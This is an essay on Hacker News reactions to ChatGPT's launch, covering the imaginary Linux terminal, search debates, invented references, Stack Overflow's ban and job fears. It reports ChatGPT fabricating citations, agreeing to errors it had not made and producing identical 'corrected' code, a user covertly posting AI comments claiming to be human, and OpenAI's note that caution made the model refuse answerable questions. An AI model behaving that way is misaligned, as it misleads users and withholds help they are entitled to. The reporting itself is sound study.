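# How Hacker News reacted to the launch of ChatGPT, November and December 2022

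## The first threads: what impressed commenters and what did not

Hacker News is a link-sharing and discussion forum run by the start-up investor Y Combinator. Most of its readers are programmers or company founders. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. For several weeks afterward, the forum's users tried it, posted what it wrote and argued over what the results meant.

Anyone with an account can submit a link or a question to the forum, and readers' votes give it points. A submission rises on the front page as it gains points and falls as it ages, so a thread (a submission and its comments) rarely stays near the top for much more than a day. Readers also vote on comments, and those votes help determine the order in which comments appear, but the public never sees the scores. A small staff of moderators, the best known of whom signs as "dang", changes misleading titles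 and keeps arguments under control.

Hacker News was linked to OpenAI through Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Altman was among the first founders Y Combinator funded, in 2005. He ran the firm from 2014 to 2019 and co-founded OpenAI in 2015. In December 2022, at least one commenter suspected that Y Combinator's financial interests influenced the enthusiasm on the site, but offered no evidence.

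OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT at launch as a free "research preview" of a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. It was a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write. OpenAI had then tuned it by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers that human raters prefer. Human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model that scores a reply roughly as a rater would. An algorithm then adjusted the chatbot towards high-scoring replies. This procedure does not check replies against the facts, as OpenAI acknowledged in its list of limitations. OpenAI added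 that training for caution made the model refuse questions it could have answered correctly.

OpenAI's staff did not expect ChatGPT to attract many users. According to an account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023), they bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It reached a million users within five days. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later told Forbes that nobody there had been "that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The analyst Ben Thompson suspected that price and ease of use explained the surge, since the underlying technology was about two years old. People who had read examples of GPT-3's writing could now produce their own.

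The surviving record of the threads is uneven. danieljanus.pl (2022) stored the front page at 17:00 UTC, with titles, times and submitters' names but no comments. On December 2, the only item on ChatGPT was about people tricking it, and it ranked first. By December 4, six of the thirty items were about ChatGPT or GPT-3. Copies of two long comment threads also survive, but without user names, votes or a clear sign of who was answering whom, so they show the arguments but not how many readers agreed. OpenAI's announcement had its own thread, which Michael Tsai linked to in his blog round-up *ChatGPT* (2022). No readable copy of that thread turned up, so this account lacks its points, comment count and first trials.

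Records of other early trials survive. A Telegram channel called Hacker News, which reposts the forum's links, lists a post from someone who asked for a login form in React, a popular web-programming library, and received the code. Gaelan Steele gave ChatGPT the free-response part of the 2022 AP Computer Science A exam, which American secondary-school pupils take for university credit. It scored 32 out of 36, according to Tsai's round-up. The user Terretta asked for a pinned comment in the style of dang, and ChatGPT wrote one that welcomed the discussion and directed everyone to the guidelines.

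### Degrave's imaginary computer

At 21:19 UTC on December 3, a user submitted "Building a Virtual Machine Inside ChatGPT", a blog post by the machine-learning researcher Jonas Degrave. A virtual machine is a computer that exists only as software on another computer. Degrave told ChatGPT to act as a Linux terminal, a text window for typing commands to the operating system, and to reply only with what the terminal would print. It printed a plausible home directory. When he created a file of jokes, the file appeared in the next listing. ChatGPT also gave correct output for short Python programs, including a very inefficient one for finding the first ten prime numbers, which it answered faster than Degrave's own computer. It returned web pages too, although it had no internet connection. One page offered a chatbot called Assistant, trained by OpenAI, and Degrave had that chatbot act as a terminal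 as well.

ChatGPT produced all of this by predicting text, with no Linux system behind it. The web holds vast numbers of terminal sessions, in manuals, tutorials and requests for help, in which each command is followed by its output. A model that has learned to continue such text can continue a session. Its only record of the machine's state is the conversation, so the joke file "exists" because the command that created it is still part of the text from which the model predicts. The prime numbers probably came quickly because the first ten primes are among the most familiar sequences in programming, so the model could print them without testing any candidates.

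A small experiment in another thread showed where the imitation fails. A commenter asked what happens when you enter "ping 16843009" in a Linux terminal. Ping checks whether another machine responds, and a network address consists of four numbers between 0 and 255, which can also be written as one large number. Because 16,843,009 is 256³ + 256² + 256 + 1, the command contacts the address 1.1.1.1. ChatGPT answered 168.43.9.0. It had, in effect, split up the digits to look like an address instead of doing the arithmetic, and someone who did not already know the answer would have had little reason to doubt it.

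Some readers started building things right away. Less than eleven hours after Degrave's post appeared, another user submitted "Building an interpreter for my programming language with ChatGPT", and the next afternoon someone posted a code repository made entirely with the chatbot. The Hacker News channel also carried a project that connected ChatGPT to a real terminal, which is a more consequential idea than the imaginary one because a real terminal returns real errors. A commenter in a thread two days later described the procedure: let the model run its code, feed the output back, ask whether it looks right, and repeat until it passes. The commenter added that the model could write its own tests too, since people don't get code right on the first try either.

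### "Google Is Done"

The most sweeping prediction of the first days was about search. "Google Is Done" appeared on the forum around December 1, judging by the Telegram channel, which lists it directly after the monthly hiring thread for December. It linked to a tweet that compared ChatGPT's answers with Google's results and said Google had lost.

Commenters began by checking the sample answers. One sample question was how to write a differential equation in LaTeX, the typesetting system that mathematicians use. ChatGPT's answer looked tidier, but one reader preferred Google's. ChatGPT had recommended a layout that a single equation does not usually need, without mentioning that this layout removes the equation's number. It had also left out the symbol for partial derivatives, and it had said it would display the finished output but printed the source code again. Another reader looked up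 a Borges fable that ChatGPT had summarised and found that the summary got the ending wrong.

The argument about cost was better informed. A commenter who had heard a talk on it reported that Google was spending heavily on language models but could not yet afford to put them into its largest products. The commenter recalled that costs would have to fall at least tenfold first, because search handles enormous volumes and earns almost nothing per query. Someone objected that Google's search advertising brought in more than $100 billion a year, which might come to over seven cents a search. Another commenter gave OpenAI's price for its largest GPT-3 model as two cents for about 600 words. At that price, a 200-word answer would cost roughly a tenth of the revenue from an average search, which is expensive but hardly prohibitive.

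These are averages, however, and many searches show no advertisements at all; one commenter guessed that 95 percent of their own showed none. In a December 14 update, Tsai quoted Dare Obasanjo, who summarized Google employees as saying that an AI answer cost 10 to 100 times as much to serve as a web search and came too slowly. The commenter who reported the tenfold target thought it could be reached within a few years. Another pointed to Pathways, a Google design that activates only part of a network for each query, so that easy questions need not cost as much as hard ones. On this evidence, cost was a reason for Google to delay AI answers but was unlikely to keep it from ever offering them.

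Advertising was a harder problem for Google because cheaper computing would not solve it. Google earns money when people look at pages of results. If a single reply settles the question, the user has no reason to scroll, click or search again. Google drew nearly 80 percent of its revenue from advertising, so it would undermine its own business by supplying that reply. Some commenters thought this protected Google, since a chatbot did not compete for advertisers. Others replied that a rival only had to take Google's users, and the revenue would go with them. Amazon had already drawn away users searching for products. A start-up could also charge a subscription, but Google's advertisers would not welcome it if Google did the same.

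One commenter ruled out GPT-like systems for any use in which truth matters, arguing that the most likely continuation of a sentence is not even an approximation of a true one. The commenter acknowledged that people make things up too, but said they can only do it so fast and a few pointed questions usually expose them, while a computer can do it without limit.

Defenders of ChatGPT pointed out that Google made mistakes too. It had begun to show short extracted answers above its links, and commenters had collected some bad ones. Asked when the moon exploded, Google gave a date in June 1178. Asked who wrote "When Will I Be Loved", it gave Linda Ronstadt, who recorded the song, instead of Phil Everly, who wrote it. In this argument, the number of errors mattered less than whether readers could catch them. The moon example is the weaker one because Google was quoting an article about five medieval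 monks who believed they had seen an explosion, and the link directly below let a reader find the error in seconds. The Ronstadt answer came with no link, so it had the same defect as ChatGPT's answers.

Even single tests were hard to interpret. One commenter reported that the model got a basic physics question about whether heavier objects fall faster in a vacuum completely wrong. Another asked ChatGPT the same question and posted a correct answer. OpenAI had warned that rewording a prompt slightly or trying it again could change the answer, so a screenshot of one reply, good or bad, was weaker evidence than either side took it to be.

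A few commenters discussed how language models and search might coexist. One, who worked with language models professionally, expected them to be most useful inside existing products, with search used to confirm answers and give context. Another predicted that by the time such a model could replace Google, Google would be using one alongside its index and would still be better. A third thought ChatGPT might take over nearly all of their code-related searches, more than half of their total, in three or four years.

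### The "plausible idiot"

According to danieljanus.pl, a user submitted atomic14's *Using ChatGPT As a Co-Founder* (2022) at 10:03 UTC on December 5. Its author had used the chatbot to plan a start-up, including the product description, cloud infrastructure, elevator pitch, business plan and an idea for a logo, and found it surprisingly helpful. The first comment in the stored copy of the thread is much less favorable. The commenter called ChatGPT "a plausible idiot" that is right often enough to convince anyone who does not know the subject, but too often wrong to rely on.

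As evidence, the commenter described asking ChatGPT to convert 32 to binary. The correct answer is 100000, but ChatGPT offered several methods that all ended in something like 0100, and correcting it did not help. It also mentioned "the 24th place", which briefly confused the commenter because 24 is the sum of two binary place values, 8 and 16, and so seemed as if it might be relevant.

One commenter replied that tokenisation was to blame. Software cuts text into common fragments, or tokens, before a language model receives it, so 101 may arrive as "10" and "1" instead of three separate digits. The commenter said that a model that reads raw bytes, such as Google's ByT5, would do the conversion almost perfectly, and that OpenAI had accepted the weakness in order to handle longer texts. This is a good explanation of some failures. It fits the case of a Wordle player in the same thread who asked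 for a five-letter word matching a pattern and got six-letter suggestions.

The way the model cuts up digits does not explain all of the mistakes, and it has little to do with ChatGPT's failure on a puzzle from another commenter: a friend has two tokens, I have six but owe the friend one, and a toy costs seven. Together they have eight, because a debt between them does not change the total. ChatGPT subtracted the debt, arrived at seven, and concluded that seven was not enough to buy a toy that cost seven. When asked whether that was logical, it answered that it was. One reader said that clearer wording fixed the problem, but the original poster tried the new wording and got the same nonsense. Someone else did get the model to admit its mistake, but another reader objected that it would just as readily admit to mistakes it had not made. The model was producing the form of an argument without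 any reliable check on whether the steps followed.

Commenters also reported some successes that are hard to dismiss. One who was starting a jigsaw-puzzle company had asked ChatGPT for advertising copy, and it had written about half the text now on the company's website. Some lines had made both partners laugh aloud. The commenter was a self-described bad copywriter, so the bar was low, but the task also suited ChatGPT because the owners could discard bad lines without losing anything. Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter proposed the general rule that AI is useful to the degree that being wrong is okay. By that rule, it is better suited to writing poems and slogans than to driving cars. Another commenter, whose wife was a physician, said she had asked ChatGPT medical questions and found the answers nearly always wrong in subtle and dangerous ways. The commenter, who was not a doctor, had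 thought the answers looked fine.

The best evidence that ChatGPT did more than retrieve text came from a programmer who showed it a sample of a notation for describing web interfaces. The programmer had invented the notation a month earlier, so the training data could not have included any examples. ChatGPT wrote a new description with correct syntax and used elements in sensible places where the sample had not used them. It also summarised a private, uncommented program fairly accurately. Another commenter asked for help with a plan to combine 3D printing and crafts in a new way, but the answers kept reverting to combinations already common on blogs. These reports are compatible, because applying a pattern in a new setting is easier than helping with an idea for which the pattern is misleading.

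Several commenters were more surprised by other people's lack of enthusiasm than by the chatbot itself. One had shown it to a friend in finance, who called its answers good but rather basic, and the commenter could not understand how that could be anyone's whole reaction. Another imagined the same commenters at the Wright brothers' first flight, unimpressed because they had already been up in a balloon. A third complained that sceptics kept changing what counted as intelligence. They had said chess required it until a computer played chess, and now they were doing the same with programming.

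The sceptics' better reply was that they *were* impressed. One called ChatGPT an astonishingly good predictor of text, far beyond what they had believed possible, but denied that it was close to general intelligence. Others distrusted extrapolation. One recalled that in 2009 it had seemed reasonable to expect cars without steering wheels in showrooms within ten years. Much of the disagreement arose because enthusiasts compared ChatGPT with the chatbots of 2020, while sceptics compared it with a colleague whose work they would not have to check.

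Twitter was more positive than Hacker News, as far as the two can be compared. In a December 2022 study, Mubin Ul Haque and colleagues sorted 10,732 tweets by early users into topics and judged the sentiment within each. Most of the users were strongly positive about the effects on software development and about ChatGPT as entertainment and a creative aid. Only a limited share worried about misuse, chiefly in education. Hacker News commenters were just as delighted by the code and verse, but they checked the answers far more, perhaps because people reading a comment thread often try the question themselves, while a good answer can spread on Twitter without anyone testing it.

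### Search and code since then

The forecasts about search were the first that could be checked. Language Log's *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?* cited, among the signs of enthusiasm, a New York Post headline from December 6, 2022 that ChatGPT could eliminate Google within two years. Two years later Google was still the dominant search engine, but it had changed as the less excitable commenters expected. In May 2024 it began to place AI-written summaries above its results for users in the United States, and that October OpenAI gave ChatGPT a web search with links to sources. Both companies had added features that commenters in the thread said they lacked.

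On code, the bold predictions have proved more accurate than the cautious ones. One commenter in the co-founder thread expected it to take ten to fifteen years before programmers spent much of their time editing the output of language models. Another replied that it could take that long only if all progress stopped within thirty days, since a model with a compiler could already almost do the work by correcting its own errors. In November 2026, Willison (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 could write 3D graphics for the browser without Three.js, the library that programmers normally use to make such work manageable. He found the version with the library slightly easier to understand, but said he rarely looks at the code for these projects. In 2022, a sceptic had dismissed ChatGPT's programs as advanced autocomplete for as long as a senior engineer had to read every line.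 Willison, an experienced engineer, no longer reads most of the lines, at least for 3D scenes, where a mistake is usually visible on the screen and does little harm.

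## Invented references and the Stack Overflow ban

Most of the errors that commenters caught in the first days concerned real things, such as a binary number or the ending of a Borges fable. *ChatGPT produces made-up nonexistent references*, a thread from the same week that reached 236 points, was about books that did not exist. The user msravi had searched Google for works on the mathematical properties of lists with little success, and then asked ChatGPT. It offered five, each with a title, an author and a web link. When msravi checked them, every reference turned out to be false.

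Many details in the false references were real. The references listed David H. D. Warren, who wrote the first compiler for the programming language Prolog, as the author of "List Processing in Prolog". They listed the mathematician Peter J. Cameron as the author of "Introduction to the Mathematics of Lists", a book that does not appear in his publication list. The link for that book began with Cambridge University Press's real web address, followed by the invented title with hyphens between the words and a string of 32 letters and digits. Another link began with a real directory at Carnegie Mellon University, but a commenter found that it belonged to Frank Pfenning, a professor there, and not to the supposed author.

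The imitation failed in the arbitrary parts of the links. A link to the publisher Springer contained a thirteen-digit book number. The last digit is a checksum of the other twelve and should have been 5 instead of 1, so the number was not valid for any book. The link to ResearchGate, a site where scientists share papers, opened, but it led to a paper on "Grain mixes for subgrade layers". ResearchGate finds a page by the number in the address and ignores the title, and the invented number happened to belong to that paper.

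A commenter had seen the same thing in Copilot, a tool that completes programmers' code. If a programmer began a note with "see this StackOverflow post", Copilot often added a link that looked right but led nowhere. The commenter guessed that the model had learned where programmers put long URLs containing numbers, but not that each URL points to a specific page. Another user had watched Copilot cite a post about a Windows bug. The post did not exist, and the user could find no evidence of the bug, but the code that followed was good.

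ChatGPT could also repeat an invented detail later in a conversation. One user asked for books on urban history, and ChatGPT credited Joel Kotkin's *The City: A Global History* to a "Thomas Kaufmann". When the user then asked about Kotkin, ChatGPT listed the book under his name but added Kaufmann as co-author, presumably because that name was already in the text it was predicting from.

Others who repeated msravi's question got different results. One got no references, only an explanation of what a list is. Another got five textbooks, some of them real. A commenter accused msravi of cherry-picking and said the proper test was to ask several times in fresh conversations and count the results.

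### Why the model did not say "I don't know"

The first person to reply told msravi that this behaviour was called hallucination, the usual term among machine-learning researchers for a model's fluent, confident statement that is false or made up. Another commenter preferred "stochastic parroting", from critics' phrase for models that string words together by probability without regard to meaning. A third suggested "confabulation", the neurological term for unknowingly filling gaps in memory with invented stories. One reader had an elderly neighbour with this condition, and had found her stories plausible until she told one about the reader. Confabulation is the closest analogy, although it still compares a program to a patient, because a hallucination in the medical sense is a disturbance of the senses.

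The commenter who preferred parroting also argued that a language model makes things up because it must always predict a next word. Another replied that "I don't know" consists of words too, so the model could predict those instead. ChatGPT often did say that it lacked information. But users found that it could answer the same question in a new conversation or with different wording, so a refusal was poor evidence that the model could not answer.

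Someone then asked why the software could not say "I'm not sure" whenever the probability of the best next word dropped. Radford Neal, a statistician known for his work on neural networks, replied that the probability applies to a particular wording, and a single fact can be worded in many ways. He gave the example of explaining how owls catch mice. A correct answer might begin with researchers in Britain, owls in Europe, birds' claws or the places where mice live, but there are only a few common ways to say that one doesn't know.

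Suppose, for example, that a model assigns a total probability of 90 percent to correct answers, spread evenly over 30 wordings, and the remaining 10 percent to "I don't know", spread evenly over two wordings. Each correct wording then has a probability of 3 percent, and each wording of "I don't know" has 5 percent. A program that picks the most likely reply will output "I don't know", even though a correct answer is nine times as likely overall. To avoid this, the program would have to group the wordings that mean the same thing and add up their probabilities.

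Multiple-choice questions remove the difficulty because each answer has only one wording (A, B, C or D). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's measurements of its later model GPT-4 on such questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probability GPT-4 gave to an answer was fairly close to how often such answers were right. So the probabilities can carry information about truth, as the questioner had hoped, but that information is hard to extract in ordinary prose.

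Neal also objected that a model that imitates its training text is *supposed* to say "I don't know" about as often as the people who wrote that text, even when other people in the same text know the answer. Another commenter thought such admissions were underrepresented in the text, because people who don't know something either look it up or don't post. Either way, the frequency of these admissions reflects people's writing habits and is little guide to what the model can answer.

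Neal concluded that turning a predictor of text into a source of facts was misguided and would fail in "mysterious ways", probably dangerous ones. He thought such a model would be more useful for making predictions. For instance, a teacher could give it exam questions to see what mistakes students were likely to make. Others wanted to build checks around the model. One compared it to the vision system in a self-driving car, which nobody connects directly to the pedals. Another planned to have software look up each reference and, if it didn't exist, ask ChatGPT for new ones until one did.

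Another explanation was that training rewards guessing. One commenter said that training reinforces the model's guess when it gets the next word right, so everything it gets right is a guess that worked. OpenAI's launch post gave three reasons why false answers were hard to fix. Training had no check against facts, and making the model more cautious led it to refuse questions needlessly. The third reason concerned the trainers' sample conversations, where the ideal reply depends on what the model knows, which the trainer can't see. If a trainer writes down a fact the model has not learned, the example teaches it to answer confidently without the knowledge, while writing "I don't know" about something the model *has* learned teaches it to withhold a correct answer.

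Some users hoped that correction would help, since ChatGPT usually agreed when they pointed out a mistake and often explained it well. One suggested that the complaint triggered a kind of plausibility check, which the software might run on all its answers. The user ncallaway tested this by asking for a function to merge two sorted lists of numbers. The code looked fine and worked on the one case ncallaway tried, but ncallaway then told ChatGPT, without grounds, that one of the conditions was wrong. It agreed, explained the supposed error in detail and supplied "corrected" code that was identical to the original. One trial cannot show how common this was, but it does show that ChatGPT could admit to an error without having found one.

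### The ban of December 5

Stack Overflow is a question-and-answer site for programmers, where readers vote on answers and writers earn reputation points from the votes. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users were pasting other people's questions into the chatbot and posting its replies. The volunteer moderators banned the practice on December 5, 2022.

In their announcement on Stack Overflow, the moderators wrote that ChatGPT's answers had a low average accuracy but typically looked good, took almost no effort to produce and came from people who often could not or would not check them. Users had posted thousands of these answers, and it often took a careful reading by someone who knew the subject to see that one was bad. This had "effectively swamped" the volunteers. The moderators therefore decided to sanction users for posting ChatGPT's answers, even when a post would otherwise have been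 acceptable, instead of judging each post. They called the ban temporary because only the moderators on duty that weekend had agreed to it, and they did not think they had the right to impose a permanent one.

In the discussion below the announcement, someone objected that people post wrong answers too. The best reply was that bad human answers are usually recognisable, because they lack explanations or are poorly written, and that no person can produce so many. Some long-standing users who had previously written only a few answers posted more than 50 in less than a day. Another user feared that Stack Overflow would become a factory in which people checked facts for AI models.

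The Verge reported in *AI-generated answers temporarily banned on coding Q&A site Stack Overflow* (2022) that reactions to the ban were "broadly supportive" on Hacker News and similar forums. One Hacker News user found ChatGPT's answers about code wrong more often than right, and was most alarmed by "how confidently incorrect it was". But the supporters doubted that moderators could identify ChatGPT's answers.

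That doubt was well founded. In msravi's thread, a user had tried a detector built for GPT-2, a predecessor of ChatGPT. It rated a ChatGPT essay against pineapple on pizza as 99.98 percent likely to be fake, and gave an essay on the Battle of Agincourt almost as high a score. But when the user pasted the Agincourt essay at the end of their own comment, the detector rated the whole text as 99.98 percent likely to be real. With the essay at the beginning instead, that score was 97.71 percent, and deleting one word then lowered it to 54 percent. The detector could catch people who pasted an answer unchanged, but it was too unreliable to justify punishing anyone.

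One popular proposal on Stack Overflow, which did not rely on detecting AI-written answers, would have made new users wait at least an hour between answers instead of three minutes, on the grounds that a good answer takes time to write and test. Critics objected that waiting does not make anyone check an answer, and that an expert with a free hour can write several good ones. Within days, the company raised the wait for users with little reputation to 30 minutes.

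Later research mostly supported the moderators' description of the problem. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from the site and found incorrect information in 52 percent of them. Participants in its user study overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time. *Unraveling the Impact*, a study of the ban itself, found that answers on Stack Overflow gained more upvotes afterwards, but users posted less and fewer people contributed for the first time.

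Enforcing the ban also caused a dispute. In 2023 Stack Exchange, the company that runs the site, largely stopped moderators from removing posts they only suspected were AI-generated, according to a discussion on the Python forum, *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*. Many moderators went on strike that summer.

### Hacker News's own rule

Hacker News users soon wanted a similar ban for their forum. The moderator dang replied in December 2022 that one already existed, since the site had never allowed bots or generated comments. He linked to earlier rulings going back to 2019. He had banned a few accounts that seemed to be posting generated text, and he accepted that he would sometimes be wrong. He thought the better remedy was for people to write comments so thoughtful that nobody would wonder whether ChatGPT had produced them.

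In the replies, the user swader999 ran an unannounced test by posting several wordy, agreeable comments written by OpenAI's model, one of which included a claim to be a real person. Readers noticed that the comments lacked content and did not match the user's earlier style, but they disagreed about whether a program had written them or a person was imitating one until swader999 revealed the source. Another commenter argued that generated comments do harm even when they fool no one, because readers decide how far to trust a comment partly by who wrote it, and they have to check a generated one from scratch unless a user they trust vouches for it.

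For three years the rule stayed out of the written guidelines. Early in 2023, dang asked readers to flag generated comments and report them by email. Around September 2025, dang was still reluctant to write the rule down, because it arguably followed from the existing guidelines, things were changing quickly and the community was handling it well. That December, a user asked in an *Ask HN* thread whether the guidelines should at least forbid replies like "I asked Gemini, and Gemini said".

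In March 2026 the moderators added a rule to Hacker News's guidelines that forbids both generated and AI-edited comments. The thread about it, submitted by usefulposter under the title *Don't post generated/AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans*, reached 4,102 points in about a day. Most of the objections concerned the words "AI-edited". A commenter with dyslexia, who wrote in English as a second language and had lost votes before over spelling and style, asked whether even a grammar check now broke the rule. Others predicted that the rule would be impossible to enforce and would lead to false accusations.

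The moderator dang explained that edited comments were included in the rule partly to protect such users. He had seen people attacked after they used ChatGPT to correct their English, when readers would have been kinder to the mistakes. He promised to apply the rule with caution. This defence of the advice is reasonable, but it does little for someone whom readers had already punished for bad grammar.

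The rule covers comments only. In July 2026, dang wrote that Hacker News had no such rule yet for linked articles, though he planned to let readers give suspected AI writing as a reason for flagging one. In the same discussion, a commenter who reviews technical documents at work wrote that when a generated document has a gap, the reviewer can't tell whether the author misunderstood the subject or failed to proofread. Better models would not necessarily solve this problem. The commenter later dismissed another participant's reply as clearly AI-written, which the participant denied.

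### What later tests found

In *ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers*, Zuccon, Koopman and Shaik (2023) provided the count that a commenter had asked msravi for. They asked ChatGPT 160 questions about agriculture and requested evidence each time. It gave 450 references, of which 385 (86 percent) did not exist. All but about ten of the 65 real ones were Wikipedia pages, whose titles are easy to guess from the topic.

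The false references resembled msravi's. The journals were often real and suited to the subject, and the volume and issue matched the year, but the page numbers ran from one article into another. The named authors were often real researchers, some of them in medicine. The study shows that msravi's result was not an isolated case, but its 86 percent figure is not a general error rate, because the study covered one field and used a prompt that demanded references.

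A theoretical explanation followed the same year, when Kalai and Vempala (2023) showed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model which predicts text well will state some falsehoods even if its training text contains none. The clearest case is a fact that follows no pattern, such as a birthday or the number in a web address. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong after its initial training. The number of facts that appear once gives an estimate of how many never appeared at all, much as a birdwatcher who keeps seeing new species should expect to have missed many others.

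In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues generalised the result by comparing writing a statement with judging whether one is valid. Any language model can be used as a judge by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that often confuses true and false statements on this test must also often produce false ones, because its rate of false output is at least twice its rate of misjudgement, with some small corrections. The proof does not depend on predicting one word at a time, so the explanation many commenters gave in 2022 was too narrow.

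The theory doesn't require Neal's pessimism either. A program that has a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues argue that finished chatbots still hallucinate because of the tests developers use to compare them. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guessed would outscore an otherwise equal model that admitted uncertainty. The commenter who blamed rewards for guessing had the right idea, though the tests were as much to blame as the training.

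They propose stating a penalty in the test's instructions. If a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses nine, a model that is right with probability *p* can expect *p* − 9(1 − *p*) points for answering. That is positive only if *p* is above 90 percent, so below that the model should say "I don't know". Developers would have to adopt such scoring in the main tests, because a separate test for hallucination would have little influence compared with all the others.

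Models without web search were still inventing references in 2025. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different wrong title for Kalai's dissertation. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, a current help page, still warns that the model may sound confident when it is wrong, and recommends search for answers with citations. Search largely solves msravi's problem, since a link that the software has just retrieved normally exists. But the linked page may not support the claim, and Zuccon and colleagues found that even ChatGPT's real references often did not. No single current error rate is comparable with the 86 percent of 2023, because rates now depend so much on the questions, whether the model uses search, and how "I don't know" is scored.

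Stack Overflow's ban is still in force. The July 29, 2026, version of its *Policy* (2026) covers all generative AI and forbids using it even to reword one's own answers. The original text, which Willison (2022) quoted the day after the ban, said that recognising bad answers took "at least some" expertise. The current text says "significant" expertise, a small change that suggests bad answers became harder to spot.

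The ban could not stop people from asking their questions elsewhere. The site's public data show 207,169 new questions in the peak month of March 2014, 109,120 in November 2022 and 969 in September 2026, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). The number had almost halved before ChatGPT appeared, and it has fallen by 99 percent since. The data omit deleted questions, and older months have had more time for deletions, so the true decline is probably steeper. In surveys cited in Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 79 percent in 2025.

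The people who answered questions have been leaving too. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports that Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with the highest reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate. In late October 2026, Stack Overflow's head of community responded to claims that the site was dead. According to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), she or he said that people now reach the site's knowledge by other routes, but that neither the knowledge nor the company has gone away. The company now licenses its archive of human answers to AI developers.

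## What the threads said about programming jobs

In the week that Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT's answers, programmers on Hacker News were also asking whether the chatbot would take their jobs. After ChatGPT's first weekend, rich_sasha started a discussion titled *Software Careers Post ChatGPT+*, which reached 86 points. The poster thought ChatGPT was far from building whole products but far ahead of GPT-3, and asked whether it was already better than cheap offshore coders, who had not threatened the profession much. The poster also asked what software engineers would do all day if any layperson could order a program in plain English, and whether manual skills might outlast thinking skills.

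At about the same time, triyambakam asked software engineers (SWEs) in *How do you see tech like ChatGPT changing the SWE profession?* how they saw their work changing and whether they were worried.

In each thread, someone posted ChatGPT's own answer. One answer was that AI would take over routine tasks such as writing code and debugging, and leave people the harder problems. The other was a suggestion that engineers develop their visual and fine motor skills. A reader pointed out that this just restated rich_sasha's question.

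Some commenters were frightened. The developer yagodragon wrote of "crippling anxiety", arguing that most programmers know their tools only superficially because new frameworks appear every three to five years, and that ChatGPT could supply exactly that kind of knowledge for a great many tools. One reply advised quizzing ChatGPT for a while to see what it was not. Another advised waiting until the situation was clearer.

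### Cheap code and its bugs

The user joshuahedlund compared programmers with truck drivers, who might have panicked about self-driving vehicles ten years earlier but were in short supply in 2022. In reply, steve_adams_86 argued that the law, the difficulty of machine vision and the awkward last stretch of each delivery had protected trucking. A truck that locks up on the road is a serious problem, while a programmer can reject bad code in seconds and ask for another version.

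A commenter in the co-founder thread argued that programming jobs could disappear before AI mastered the last few percent of the work, because clients would accept bugs that would be fatal in a self-driving car. The commenter expected low-end software shops to go first, and wages to fall even for those who kept their jobs, because more people would be able to do the work.

Both arguments assume that someone notices the bugs or can live with them. An experiment in rich_sasha's thread casts doubt on this. QuadmasterXLII had a function that recorded the unsaved changes in a project, leaving out a certain type of file. It crashed on old versions of git, the program that tracks changes to code, because those versions could not leave files out. ChatGPT proposed checking whether git's help text mentioned the feature and doing without it if not. The explanation was clear and the code looked elegant,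 but the check never found the feature, so the function now included the unwanted files on every version of git. The project's seven or eight automatic tests all passed because none of them checked which files were left out.

A client would probably not have found that bug for months. Another user, hansonkd, had spent the weekend trying to get ChatGPT to write a B-tree, a structure databases use to keep records in order. He or she concluded that only people with a strong computer science background should use it for code. After about 30 hours of use, qualudeheart agreed and compared ChatGPT to a junior programmer, whose work is useful to someone who knows enough to check it.

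### How juniors become seniors

The user gardenhedge wrote that ChatGPT would affect junior programmers but that "us more experienced folk" would be fine for now, because senior programmers spend much of their time on planning, design, meetings and reviewing other people's code. Another user, lordswork, then asked how juniors would ever become seniors if an AI could do all of their work.

Nobody had a convincing answer for junior programmers. One commenter suggested that they specialise in technologies too new for the training data, but new technologies also have few experienced people to learn from, and later models are trained on them too. Another expected juniors to manage, because programmers already skip subjects that their predecessors had to learn, such as electronics and the workings of processors. That is true, but they can safely skip how processors work only because a processor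 almost always does what its manual says, and ChatGPT's code was not that reliable.

The original poster, rich_sasha, compared programmers to blacksmiths. Industrial machines replaced most smiths, and the older ones probably took their knowledge of metal into the new factories, but no new smiths followed except in small niches. Senior developers might likewise fill the first jobs directing AI, with few new developers coming after them. A senior developer added that even experienced programmers need practice, and that after long periods without programming they got worse at solving higher-level problems too.

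The commenters did not raise another problem, which is companies' incentive to train juniors. A company pays to train a junior now, but a competitor may hire that person away once they become productive. If AI makes juniors less useful during their training, each company has more reason to leave the training to others, even though all of them will need seniors later.

The user rvz thought senior programmers were also in danger, and predicted that a team of five juniors and five seniors would shrink to two or three seniors. Someone asked for evidence and noted that image generators had not yet caused any obvious collapse in commissions for artists. In triyambakam's thread, rvz was more cautious, writing that ChatGPT would not replace anything serious or critical soon because it did not explain its output transparently.

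### Whether the world wants more software

Many objections concerned what programmers do apart from typing code. _benj wrote that people without technical training often cannot say what a program should do, and that even engineers may not fully understand the requirements until they have built a first version. Another commenter argued that a description precise enough to rule out misunderstanding would need a strict syntax, and so would become a programming language.

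This is a good argument against replacing programmers with a single request to ChatGPT, but a weaker one against replacing them with a conversation. If people discover what they want by looking at a first version, a tool that produces one in minutes lets them find out sooner. One commenter had already described working this way, starting from a specification and revising the results with ChatGPT's help. The user still has to notice what is wrong, but a client may be able to do that for a simple website.

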